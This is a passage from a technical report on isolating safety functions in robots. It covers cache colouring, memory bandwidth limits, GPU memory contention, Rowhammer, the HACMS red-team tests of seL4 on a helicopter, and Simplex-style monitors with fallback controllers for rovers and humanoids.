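3. The hypervisor gives each partition only memory pages of its own colours.
4. Linux can then fill its own 768 kilobytes of cache but cannot displace anything in the module's 256 kilobytes.

The drawback of cache colouring is that each partition has less cache. In the SP-IMPact tests, the image-processing benchmark ran 1.45 times slower with two colours than with the whole cache, even with no interference. With five colours, it ran 1.18 times slower. Programs that used little memory hardly slowed down.

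Under interference, two colours reduced that benchmark's slowdown from 2.25 to 1.94 times, and four reduced it to 1.80 times. Four colours removed only about a third of the added time because the partitions still competed for the bus and main memory.

Colouring also leaves the cache's internal buffers and banks shared. When Bechtel and Yun divided the cache on the Raspberry Pi 3, the share of the test program's requests that missed the cache fell from 20.25 to 0.32 per cent, but the program still slowed by a similar amount to before. The 8.7-fold slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 4 also occurred with a divided cache.

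### Bandwidth reservation

Bandwidth reservation limits how often a partition can access memory. In the design by Oliveira and colleagues, the hypervisor enforces a budget of accesses and renews it at the start of each period.

1. The designer gives the Linux partition a budget of, say, 100 accesses every 10 µs, which the hypervisor divides among the partition's cores.
2. A hardware counter in each core counts that core's accesses.
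3. If a core uses up its share after 4 µs, the counter interrupts it and the hypervisor keeps it idle for the other 6 µs.
4. A timer then restores the budget and the core continues.

If each access moves 64 bytes, this budget allows an average of 640 MB/s. The researchers limited the interfering partition this way and measured how much the benchmarks in the other partition slowed down.

| Budget | Period | Average limit at 64 bytes per access | Largest reported slowdown |
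|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accesses | 10 µs | 320 MB/s | Close to none |
| 100 accesses | 10 µs | 640 MB/s | 1.45 times |
| 1,000 or more | 10 µs | 6,400 MB/s or more | 2.3 times |
| 100 accesses | 1 µs | 6,400 MB/s | 1.78 times |
| 100 accesses | 1,000 µs | 6.4 MB/s | Close to none |

The strictest of these limits would make many robots useless. One uncompressed high-definition colour picture takes 6.2 megabytes, so at 6.4 MB/s Linux could read about one picture a second. At 320 MB/s, it could read 30 pictures a second but would have little bandwidth to analyse them.

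The timer also takes up processor time. It slowed the limited partition by 14.3 per cent with a 1 µs period and by less than 1 per cent with a 10 µs period. Neither setting slowed the protected partition noticeably. MemGuard, a widely used Linux program for the same purpose, had a reputation for being much slower. *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (Chen, Yun and Mancuso, 2026) traced this reputation to an earlier test that ran the benchmark on the core handling the timer for all the other cores. A newer version of MemGuard slowed the benchmark by 9 per cent with a 32 µs period, compared with 79 per cent in the earlier test.

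MemGuard runs inside the Linux kernel, so an attacker with root access can switch it off. In a robot, the memory bandwidth limit has to be enforced below Linux, as it is in the hypervisor design.

A single budget for reads and writes can also be too crude. Writes caused most of the slowdown on the Raspberry Pi 3, so Bechtel and Yun gave reads and writes separate limits. Limiting each core running a hostile program to 500 MB/s of reads and 50 MB/s of writes cut the worst slowdown from about 346 times to 1.2 times.

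Attacks on a single memory bank are harder to limit because the total traffic looks modest. Mamandipoor and colleagues found that even the strictest setting of Intel's built-in bandwidth control did not stop their attack. In a simulated chip, Sullivan and colleagues had to limit the other cores to 53 MB/s to keep the slowdown from such an attack to about 10 per cent. When they gave each bank its own budget, they got about the same protection, and harmless programs ran 5.74 times faster on average than under the overall limit. But per-bank budgets require new hardware, so they can't protect a robot with an existing chip.

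Counters in the cores also miss memory traffic from devices such as cameras and graphics processors. Oliveira and colleagues leave graphics processors and AI accelerators to future work.

### When the graphics processor shares the memory

Many robot computers run their AI models on a graphics processor (GPU) that shares main memory with the CPU cores. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured the effect of this sharing on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with shared memory like that of NVIDIA's Jetson robot computers. They ran a language model on the GPU while the CPU cores handled robot tasks such as mapping obstacles and judging distances from two cameras.

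The robot tasks ran 1.7 to 2.5 times slower alongside the language model, but they did not slow down on a server whose GPU had its own memory. The slowdown did not require malicious software, so simply talking to a robot could delay its obstacle avoidance. If the 300 µs loop ran 2.5 times slower, it would take 750 µs and still finish in time, but with less room for other interference.

An eight-billion-parameter model reads about 15 gigabytes from memory for each token (roughly a short word) it produces. The robot tasks moved at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. Reducing the number of GPU units the model could use from 48 to 8 barely reduced the interference, and the DGX Spark has no accessible control for directly limiting the GPU's memory traffic.

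Ripple instead divides the model's work into small pieces and runs each piece only when the robot tasks have time to spare. It kept missed deadlines within a target of 2 per cent. For an obstacle map updated 20 times a second, that allows one late update every 2.5 seconds, which may be acceptable if the robot moves slowly but would be far too many for a force limit. Ripple also relies on the language model's software to pause on request, so an attacker who controls Linux could bypass it.

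Measurements on Jetson computers are less complete. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) describes programs slowing one another on the GPU of a Jetson AGX Xavier. Giving one program at a time exclusive access reduced the interference but slowed some programs that used the GPU and ordinary cores together. The study did not measure how the GPU affected the ordinary cores. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, reports that memory contention can cut the output of some learned robot controllers from about 30 updates a second to between 6 and 12.

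### Delay and corruption

The interference described so far delays a correct result, whereas corruption changes the result itself. If a robot stores a force limit of 80 newtons as a binary number and the bit worth 256 flips, the protected module enforces a limit of 336 newtons, even though it still runs on time.

A robot can detect delays with a heartbeat signal. The component that monitors the heartbeat must not depend on the shared cache or memory, or the same attack could delay it too. A separate safety core with its own memory meets this condition. An attacker who causes delays could then stop the robot but could not keep the arm moving without a working force check.

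Corruption is harder to detect. The best-known way to cause it is Rowhammer, in which software accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. The software needs no permission to access the rows it changes, so page tables alone do not prevent it. *JENGA* (Abgrall, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used Rowhammer to attack one virtual machine from another and to take over an Android phone from an app with no permissions.

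The phone attack is relevant because many robots use similar Arm processors and low-power memory. However, no one seems to have publicly demonstrated Rowhammer changing a force limit in another partition of a robot controller. Designers can reduce the risk by using error-correcting memory or by keeping the limits in the processor's on-chip memory, which Rowhammer does not affect.

Some newer memory chips count how often software opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows before bits flip. In simulation, Abgrall and colleagues deliberately triggered this defence and delayed other tasks by up to 200 per cent of their worst-case running time. For the 300 µs loop, that would add 600 µs, leaving only 100 µs before the deadline.

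Changing the voltage or clock speed can also corrupt results, because a processor that runs too fast for its voltage makes mistakes. Researchers have exploited these mistakes to break into protected areas of phone and PC processors, using software that was allowed to change those settings. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the same attack between partitions on a robot controller. Martins and Pinto warn that designers sometimes can't securely divide clock and power controls, so the Linux partition should have no direct access to the controls that affect the protected module, and the firmware should reject any request outside the chip's safe range.

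## A formally verified kernel attacked from inside in the HACMS programme

The Jiao and Ringmaster tests showed how partitions behave when Linux is busy or crashes. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a harder test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which lasted from 2012 to 2017. It gave professional attackers root access to one partition on an unmanned helicopter, but they failed to break out of it and reach the rest of the aircraft.

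Engineers had rebuilt much of the helicopter's software on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that can also act as a hypervisor. Its developers have proved mathematically that the kernel's code matches its specification, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

### A helicopter that attackers took over within an hour

Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small quadcopter, and that Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that weighs about 2.1 tonnes. The slides of *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) also show autonomous trucks and a ground robot called GVR-Bot.

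The Little Bird has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and passes navigation commands to the flight computer. According to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the project's final report, the original mission software had about 87,000 lines of C++, ran on Linux and had no protection between its components.

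DARPA's red team of attackers compromised this version within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in other companies' software (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, 2018). The researchers' own account, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018), adds that the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

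### How capabilities separate software

On Linux, a program can name any file or device, and the kernel then decides whether to allow access. Someone with root access passes almost all of these checks.

seL4 uses capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, and the operations its holder may perform on it. Software without the token cannot even name the object. The kernel stores the tokens itself, and each process refers to them by their position in its own list.

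Suppose a drone runs three processes with these capabilities:

| Process | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera device: read and write | Sightings channel: send | Empty |
| Radio | Radio device: read and write | Commands channel: send | Secret key: read |
| Flight controller | Motor device: read and write | Sightings channel: receive | Commands channel: receive |

To report an obstacle, the camera process asks the kernel to send a message through slot 2. That slot holds a capability that permits sending, so the kernel delivers the message. If an attacker takes over the camera process and tries slot 3, the kernel refuses because that slot is empty. Slot 1 leads to the motors only in the flight controller's list and leads to the camera in the camera process's list, so the attacker can't reach the motors through any slot number.

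If the camera software runs on Linux in a virtual machine, an attacker with root access controls everything inside that machine but can still reach only the camera and the sightings channel outside it. The attacker can't collect more capabilities over time either, because the developers proved that no component can gain more authority than the designer's access policy allows.

Capabilities also prevent confused deputy attacks. A robot might have a logging service that is allowed to write to any file. A compromised music app could ask it to save a log under the name of the file that holds the force limits. The service has permission to write there, so it would overwrite the limits. With capabilities, the app would have to hand over a token for that file, and it doesn't have one. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's creators, writes in *seL4* that all mainstream operating systems are open to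 this kind of attack.

If the flight controller sends the camera process a request over a permitted channel and waits for the answer, a hostile camera process can stall the controller by never replying. For HACMS, the researchers developed small intermediaries that queue messages so that neither side has to wait for the other, and generated a proof that each queue works correctly.

### Rebuilding the mission computer in four steps

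Boeing could not afford to write all the mission software again, so its engineers moved it to seL4 gradually. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified version of the process:

1. They put the whole system, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got in still controlled everything.
2. They split the system into several virtual machines, with narrow channels between them.
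3. They replaced the most critical virtual machines with small programs that run directly on seL4. They wrote much of this code in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each part.

On the real helicopter, the camera software and the data recorder stayed on Linux, each in its own virtual machine. A new component checked that commands came from an authenticated ground station, and another checked that the station was authorized to give them.

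The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. HACMS therefore tested whether an attacker could get through the mission computer, not whether the camera and the flight controls could safely share one chip, as they would in a design like Jiao.

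### Six weeks outside, then root access inside

The red team had the source code, the design documents and the results of the analysis. DARPA first gave the team six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter, but the team failed. It then received root access to the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack on the old software had succeeded. DARPA does not say how long this second round lasted.

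From there, the attackers could control the camera software and send false data to the mission software. They could not reach another partition or disrupt anything outside their own.

In a public demonstration in April 2017, attackers entered the quadcopter's Linux virtual machine over Wi-Fi. On an insecure version of the software, they accessed memory outside the virtual machine, replaced the encryption keys and landed the drone in "hostile territory". On the secure version, they saw only blank memory. They then overloaded Linux until it crashed, which stopped the camera software. The drone kept flying and responding to its operator, who restarted the virtual machine within seconds.

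In its final report, the red team found no "security isolation compromises" in the formally verified components. It described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", which is more cautious than DARPA's statement that nobody has hacked the system to this day.

DARPA also invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON convention to take over the quadcopter, and none succeeded, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. Their failure adds little to the red team's result, because they had much less time than the red team, whose professionals had six weeks and the source code.

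### Two attacks in flight

On 9 February 2017, the Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while two attacks ran. Rockwell Collins's account shows that both attacks were prepared demonstrations and that Boeing wrote one of them, although DARPA describes the event as the red team trying to hack the helicopter in the air. The red team's work on the rebuilt software is therefore better evidence than the flight.

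In the first attack, a compromised USB device plugged into the data recorder's socket released a virus meant to disable the camera. The attack worked on the original software, but on the rebuilt helicopter the virus stayed in the data recorder's partition.

The second attack is more relevant to robot makers. The Little Bird has a mode in which it circles whatever point its camera is aimed at. Boeing changed the camera software to report a false point outside the helicopter's permitted flight area. The kernel delivered this message because the camera software had permission to send it.

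A geo-fence in the rebuilt part of the mission software stopped the attack. It continuously compared the helicopter's position and velocity with a boundary, and when the helicopter was about to cross, it made the helicopter circle inside the permitted area. The boundary was just a rectangle on a map, and the position came from the navigation sensors, which the camera software did not control.

seL4 can guarantee which component sent a message but not that the message is true. A robot's protected module would therefore need something like the geo-fence as well.

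A household robot would need such limits more than the helicopter did, because its force limit has to hold no matter who gives the command. HACMS generally treated any command from an authorised operator as legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft, on the grounds that a military user might have a reason for it. Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who stole an operator's identity.

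### What the proofs cover

The central proof shows that the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes, a property called functional correctness. Further proofs show that a kernel with this specification provides integrity (a component cannot change data without permission) and confidentiality (it cannot learn another component's data without permission). For some chips, another proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

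Integrity matters most for a force limit. Confidentiality protects secrets such as the encryption keys on the quadcopter.

These proofs apply only to particular chips and settings. The table combines *Verified Configurations* from the seL4 Foundation, which oversees the kernel, with news from Proofcraft (2026), which does much of the proving.

| Type of chip | Virtual machines | Code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality |
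|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Proved | Proved, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm | No | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm, as on the quadcopter | Yes | Proved | No proof listed |
| 64-bit Intel or AMD | No | Proved | No proof listed |
| 64-bit Intel or AMD, as on the helicopter | Yes | No proof listed | No proof listed |

DARPA overstates the protection on the Little Bird when it writes that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. The helicopter's mission computer had an Intel processor, and in September 2017, seven months after the final flight, Rockwell Collins still described the proof for that type of chip as unfinished. The proof that developers later completed does not cover the virtual machines that held the camera software.

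seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes one consequence of this gap, a flaw that let software crash the kernel on Intel-type chips with virtual machines switched on. To exploit it, an attacker needed a capability for unallocated memory, which a designer has no reason to give to a camera partition. But the helicopter used this kind of configuration, and no proof ruled out the flaw. The red team's failure on the Little Bird is therefore good evidence for a small kernel and a careful design, but only indirect evidence for the proofs.

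A robot maker can do better today with the verified 64-bit Arm configuration, which supports virtual machines and runs on the Jetson TX2, an older NVIDIA computer of a kind often used in robots.

### What the proofs take for granted

Even on the chips they cover best, the proofs depend on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct, that caches are managed correctly, and that the hardware works as its makers describe. If an attacker can flip bits with Rowhammer, the proofs no longer hold.

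None of seL4's verified configurations covers the start-up code or the address translation (by Arm's SMMU, for example) that restricts which memory devices can access. On a robot running seL4, protecting the force limit from being overwritten by a network card would therefore depend on unverified code.

The designer's configuration also has to be right. If someone mistakenly gives the camera process a capability for the motor device, the kernel will correctly allow it to drive the motors. A system like the Little Bird's has tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, too many to set up by hand, so the HACMS engineers used tools that generate the set-up from a description of the components and their connections. On one 32-bit Arm chip, the proofs now also cover the program that performs the set-up.

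The record so far suggests that the proofs work for the code they cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in verified code since the developers finished the first proof in 2009. They have found defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. Version 17.0.0, which the foundation's *seL4 News* announced in late 2026, fixed more of these, including several that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

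### Timing and multicore proofs in 2026

The standard version of seL4 has limited ways to divide processor time among tasks, so its developers created a version for mixed-criticality systems that can give each task a strict time budget. In Heiser's example, a network driver may use 2 µs in every 10 µs. Over a 1,000 µs control cycle, the driver could take about 200 µs, leaving 800 µs for a control loop that needs 300 µs.

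In March 2026, Heiser expected the proof of this version to be finished in 2027. Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof for RISC-V on 29 June 2026, but the 64-bit Arm proof is still in progress. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), developers found several of the bugs they fixed in July while working on these proofs.

Proving that the kernel enforces budgets correctly does not prove that a control loop meets its deadlines. The kernel normally finishes one request before it responds to another, so an urgent task may have to wait for the slowest request to finish. Heiser's team has calculated an upper limit for this wait on open-source 64-bit RISC-V processors. Its earlier calculation for Arm is out of date because Arm no longer publishes how long its processors take to execute each instruction. Most robots use Arm chips, so the robots' makers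 would have to measure the wait instead and add a safety margin.

Software can also extract secrets by measuring how long another program takes to run. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes unfinished work to prove that the kernel prevents this. Such a leak could reveal an encryption key but could not by itself change a force limit.

For robots, the largest gap in the proofs is that they cover seL4 only when it runs on a single core. seL4 can also use several cores, but that version is unproved and its developers have found defects in it. Lewis (2024), in *multikernel roadmap*, plans to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core, which is easier to verify than one kernel that coordinates them all. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

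A robot that talks, maps its surroundings and recognises objects needs far more than one core. Until the multicore proofs are ready, the verified single-core version of seL4 suits a small, separate safety computer better than a powerful chip that runs everything. Using a single core also avoids most interference through shared caches and memory.

### Why robots seldom use seL4

seL4 is free and open source, but it comes without device drivers, a file system or networking. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Robot makers get all of these with Linux, along with ROS and the software that runs neural networks on graphics processors.

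Drivers were the largest source of delay and risk in the HACMS project. One faulty communication driver made the quadcopter fail under heavy load and took at least a month of one person's work to fix, two weeks before a demonstration. In another case, a driver's clock ran 33 per cent slow, so a heartbeat timeout set to 100 milliseconds would last more than 130, and even a correct kernel would not detect the error. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the keynote speaker Anjana Rajan argues more generally that components can each behave as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable.

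A maker doesn't have to write every driver, because Linux drivers can run in virtual machines. This works for a camera or a graphics processor, but not for the motor link, because the protected module would then depend on Linux to pass on its commands. The motor driver has to be small and run directly on seL4. That seems feasible, since a second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver in 569 lines of code for LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's university built on seL4. The Linux equivalent has 4,775 lines.

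The skills needed to build on seL4 are scarcer than the code. According to Heiser, most successful seL4 products came either from close work with its creators or from companies that hired several graduates of his university. Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the Little Bird themselves, with the researchers' support. LionsOS and similar systems should make seL4 easier to build on, because they hide much of the kernel's complexity.

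Proofs also take a lot of work. The first took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a component ten times as large would take roughly 1,100 person-years. Nobody could put that much work into proving a robot's conversation software correct. A force check of a few hundred lines would take far less, and Heiser reports early signs that automated tools can verify components of that size.

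Despite the cost, the Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its electric cars since the ONVO L60 in 2024 and has extended it to other models. Heiser also lists SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and a satellite operating system from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. DARPA has applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

None of these is a robot that works beside people. Heiser does not specify which functions seL4 separates in NIO's cars, so the cars are not yet evidence that seL4 stops an attacker who has compromised the touchscreen from reaching the brakes.

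## Monitors with a fallback controller, and robots that cannot simply stop

When the Little Bird reached its geo-fence, trusted software made the helicopter circle. Cutting the power, as a cobot's safety controller does, would have crashed it. Humanoids have a milder version of this problem, because they fall over when their motors lose power. A protected module for such a robot must both refuse dangerous commands and be able to control the robot for a few seconds.

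Engineers proposed the Simplex architecture in 1994 as a safe way to try out new controllers on critical machines. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A high-performance controller, which need not be trusted, normally drives the robot. A safe controller can do much less but is simple enough to trust. A safety monitor checks the robot's condition and selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

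### The region from which the safe controller can recover

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring the robot back to a safe state. Someone balancing a broom on one palm can correct a lean of a few degrees but not one of 40 degrees.

Engineers describe the robot's condition at one instant as its state, x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds. If 0 stands for the state in which the robot is safely balanced or at rest, the recoverable region is:

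R = {x : starting from x, the safe controller brings the state to 0}

The region depends on the machine and the safe controller but not on the high-performance controller. A maker can therefore replace a neural network in that last role without recalculating the region, and the monitor's rule stays the same even if an attacker takes over the network.

For most machines, nobody can calculate R exactly. Nesti and colleagues instead look for the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits inside it:

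xᵀPx < 1

P is a table of weights that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is a single number, the instability index, which is 0 at the balanced state and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The switching rule then has three steps:

1. The high-performance controller may drive while the index is below 1.
2. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller.
3. The safe controller keeps control until the index falls below 0.1.

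Suppose the index for an upright rod is (lean ÷ 10°)² + (lean speed ÷ 50° per second)². With a lean of 6° and a speed of 30° per second, the index is 0.72 and the network keeps control. At the same lean but 45° per second, the index is 1.17 and the safe controller takes over. It hands control back at, say, 2° and 10° per second, where the index is 0.08. A real index would also depend on whether the rod is falling or coming back up.

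The gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents rapid switching between the controllers, which can itself make a machine unstable.

A monitor that checks only the present state can react too late, because one bad command could push the robot out of the region before the next check. To guarantee recovery, the monitor has to predict the next state and switch to the fallback controller if that state is outside the region. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because computing time was limited and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region, and they saw no failures from omitting it. A maker that expects attackers should include the prediction, since an attacker would look for the most damaging command.

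### A pendulum and a rover, each with two partitions

The researchers first tried the design on a rotary pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a rod swings freely from the arm's end. The controller has to keep the rod upright. A hypervisor called CLARE gave three of the chip's cores to Linux and a small neural network. The fourth core ran the safe controller and the monitor on a small real-time operating system.

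Linux had no access to the motor or the angle sensors. The safe partition measured the angles, passed them to the network and decided whether to use its reply. It also checked that replies were fresh, so the safe controller could take over if other software slowed Linux down.

When someone pushed the rod, the network's commands made it less stable. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again. Calculating the index took at most 0.38 microseconds, so the monitor needs very little computing power.

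The exchange with the network left much less time to spare. The slowest of 10,000 measurements took 3,976 microseconds of a 4,000-microsecond cycle. At one measurement per cycle, 10,000 measurements cover only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer run might well include late replies.

Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by simulating the pendulum from many points on its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5 per cent. The safe controller recovered in every simulation. They acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

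The second machine was the AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 metres a second. It had to drive along a 20-metre corridor. The safe partition controlled the link to the motors and the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The other partition had the camera, the internet connection and the neural network.

The monitor used zones around the rover instead of an ellipsoid. The safe controller capped the speed at 1.5 metres a second when an obstacle entered the outermost zone, and at 1 metre a second when it entered the next. If an obstacle entered the innermost zone, the rover stopped, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

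To test the zones, the researchers sent the rover towards a wall at nearly full speed, and it stopped in time. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it, which triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the network requested. The monitor capped the speed whenever the walls were too close, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

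This is good evidence that the monitor can contain excessive speed. It doesn't show much about the isolation, because the researchers changed the speed through a setting they had built in for the test and did not try to break through the hypervisor. They concede that this change might not be a proper cyberattack. Three of them have financial ties to Accelerat, the company behind CLARE.

A weakness that matters more to robot makers is that the side zones were too small for the rover's full speed. The researchers kept them small so that the rover would not keep stopping in a two-metre-wide corridor, and reasoned that this was safe because the network's speed commands were capped at 1 metre a second. But that cap was part of the untrusted software, and the simulated attack removed it, although the rover still got through the one run they describe.

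### A verified supervisor for nuclear inspection

*Safe-ROS* describes a supervisor for the same model of rover, intended for inspecting nuclear waste stores. Its fallback is simpler than the one in the corridor test. When the lidar detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres, the supervisor signals a relay program to replace the navigation software's speed commands with zero.

The researchers verified two parts of this arrangement. A program that explores every possible behaviour confirmed that whenever the supervisor records an obstacle as too close, it eventually records the robot as stopped. Another proof shows that a model of the relay sends only zero speeds while a stop is in force, but it does not cover the Python program on the robot.

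A guarantee that the robot will "eventually" stop is weak because it would hold even if the robot stopped a minute after hitting the wall. The researchers' verification tool could not express time limits, which they leave to future work.

The relay also lets the robot drive again when the stop signals cease. If an attacker shut down the supervisor, which shares a computer with the navigation software, the relay would therefore let the robot move. With a heartbeat, the robot could move only while the supervisor kept confirming that it was safe.

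In physical tests, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the rover's path, and it stopped each time. In simulation, the supervisor intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software to keep the rover farther from obstacles.

They warn, however, that stopping does not always make a robot safe, particularly near a hazard. A rover that halts beside radioactive waste may need a person to fetch it, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. They call for a fuller safety argument that defines safe states and recovery procedures.

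### An obstacle reported half a metre too far away

A robot's stopping distance shows how much a monitor depends on its sensors. If the robot moves at speed v, reacts after a delay t and brakes at a steady rate a, it needs:

D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance D is 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 metres. In Simplex terms, the brake is the safe controller, and the robot is in the recoverable region as long as the obstacle is more than D away. With the same delay and brakes, the 5-centimetre threshold in *Safe-ROS* would protect only a robot moving slower than about 0.29 metres per second.

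Now suppose a compromised navigation system adds half a metre to each distance it sends the monitor. The monitor is supposed to brake when the reported distance falls to 0.35 metres, but the robot reaches the obstacle when the reported distance is still 0.5 metres, so it hits at full speed.

Smaller errors can also cause a collision. If the navigation system overstates the distance to an obstacle by e, the robot is still braking when it hits the obstacle. Its impact speed is √(2ae), where a is its braking deceleration, up to its original speed.

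| Overstatement | Speed at impact | Share of the original kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops just in time | None |
| 5 cm | 0.45 m/s | 20% |
| 10 cm | 0.63 m/s | 40% |
| 20 cm | 0.89 m/s | 80% |
| 25 cm or more | 1 m/s | 100% |

A designer can allow for accidental measurement errors by making the robot brake earlier. A margin of 10 centimetres covers any error up to 10 centimetres, but an attacker would introduce a larger error.

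False speeds are almost as harmful. If the navigation system reports half the true speed, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 11 centimetres instead of 35, and the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.97 metres a second.

An attacker can make a genuine distance reading wrong just by delaying it. At an approach speed of 1 metre a second, a reading that arrives half a second late is half a metre too long.

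### Which sensors the protected module must own

Every value in the formula must therefore come from a source that the general-purpose side cannot falsify. For a wheeled robot, the module needs its own distance and speed sensors, a clock for rejecting old readings, and control of the brakes or motors.

The braking rate belongs in the safety configuration, and it has to suit the worst floor the robot will cross. Nesti and colleagues set their speed caps by experiment because the rover's wheels slid on the corridor floor. If a slippery floor halved the braking rate in the example above, the robot would need 60 centimetres to stop. Wheel speed sensors would not be enough in a skid, because the sensor on a locked wheel reads zero while the robot is still sliding.

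Navigation software can still use the protected sensors. On the rover, both partitions used the same lidar. The safe partition processed its readings and sent the distances to the network through memory that the network could read but not change. Over 99 per cent of round trips between the partitions took 10 microseconds or less.

The module can also use the camera, provided that a report from the general-purpose side, even a false one, can only slow or stop the robot. If the lidar gives a distance of 3 metres and the camera software reports a glass door at 1 metre, the module should use the smaller distance.

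A safe partition needs far more computing resources and software to control a lidar than to read an angle sensor. The pendulum's safe partition needed one core, 256 megabytes of memory and a small operating system. The rover's needed two of the chip's four cores and a complete, though stripped-down, copy of Linux with ROS 2, partly because the manufacturers supplied the lidar and motor drivers for that software. Nesti and colleagues also had to divide the board's network and USB ports between the partitions, which made the rover harder to design and debug.

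This copy of Linux had no internet access, so it was harder to attack than the other one. But it also became part of the trusted computing base.

Someone near the robot could still spoof the lidar by feeding it false signals. The researchers note that a missed obstacle would typically result from a malfunction or such spoofing, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults. A bumper wired to the module would be a useful backup at low speeds, since laser light does not affect it.

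### Why a humanoid needs more than an off switch

A wheeled robot on a level floor is usually safe once it has stopped. But cutting motor torque, the standard safety function, "doesn't work on two legs", according to Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a supplier's account of a project for an unnamed humanoid maker.

If a humanoid that weighs 35 kilograms, like the G1, loses power while standing and its centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules. That is more than twice the robot's kinetic energy when it moves at 2 metres a second. If it first crouches so that its centre of mass has only 20 centimetres left to fall, the fall releases about 69 joules.

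It may not be able to stand still and crouch straight away. A simple model treats the body as a single mass at a constant height h above the floor. The robot can stop without taking another step only if:

d > v√(h/g)

Here d is the distance from the centre of mass forward to the toes, v is the walking speed and g is gravitational acceleration. If h is 60 centimetres, a robot needs about 7 centimetres of foot ahead of its centre of mass when walking at 0.3 metres a second, and about 25 centimetres at 1 metre a second. If it has only 12 centimetres at the higher speed, it has to take at least one more step before it can stop.

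Engineers have proposed several ways of dealing with this, and a robot could combine them.

Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit uses staged power removal, which keeps the motors on until the robot is stable. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the robot's category 1 emergency stop is meant to bring it to a gentle halt without a fall. Agility's announcement, published by Business Wire, also describes FSoE, a protocol for sending emergency-stop signals and sensor readings over a robot's internal network. Like other black-channel protocols, FSoE does not protect against forgery.

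If compromised walking software carries out the stop, it can keep the robot walking after the stop signal until the power goes off. At half a metre a second, the robot would travel another half a metre during a one-second delay. The module could halve that distance by lowering the permitted speed steadily to zero over the second, and a hardware timer should then cut the power whatever the software reports. Hostile walking software could still use that second to topple the robot.

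Protected balance control would prevent that by putting a trusted controller inside the module. This controller would only have to stop the robot, with an extra step if necessary, and then lower it into a crouch or sitting position. It would not have to climb stairs or carry trays. This is the Simplex architecture again, with the ordinary walking software as the untrusted controller.

The recoverable region is much harder to calculate for a humanoid than for the pendulum, whose state consists of four numbers. The state of a humanoid with 30 joints consists of 72 numbers, made up of 30 joint angles, 30 joint speeds, and 12 numbers for the position, tilt and motion of its body. Testing every combination of ten values per number would take 10,000 simulations for the pendulum and 10⁷² for the humanoid. A maker would therefore have to rely on simplified models like the one above, with generous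 margins.

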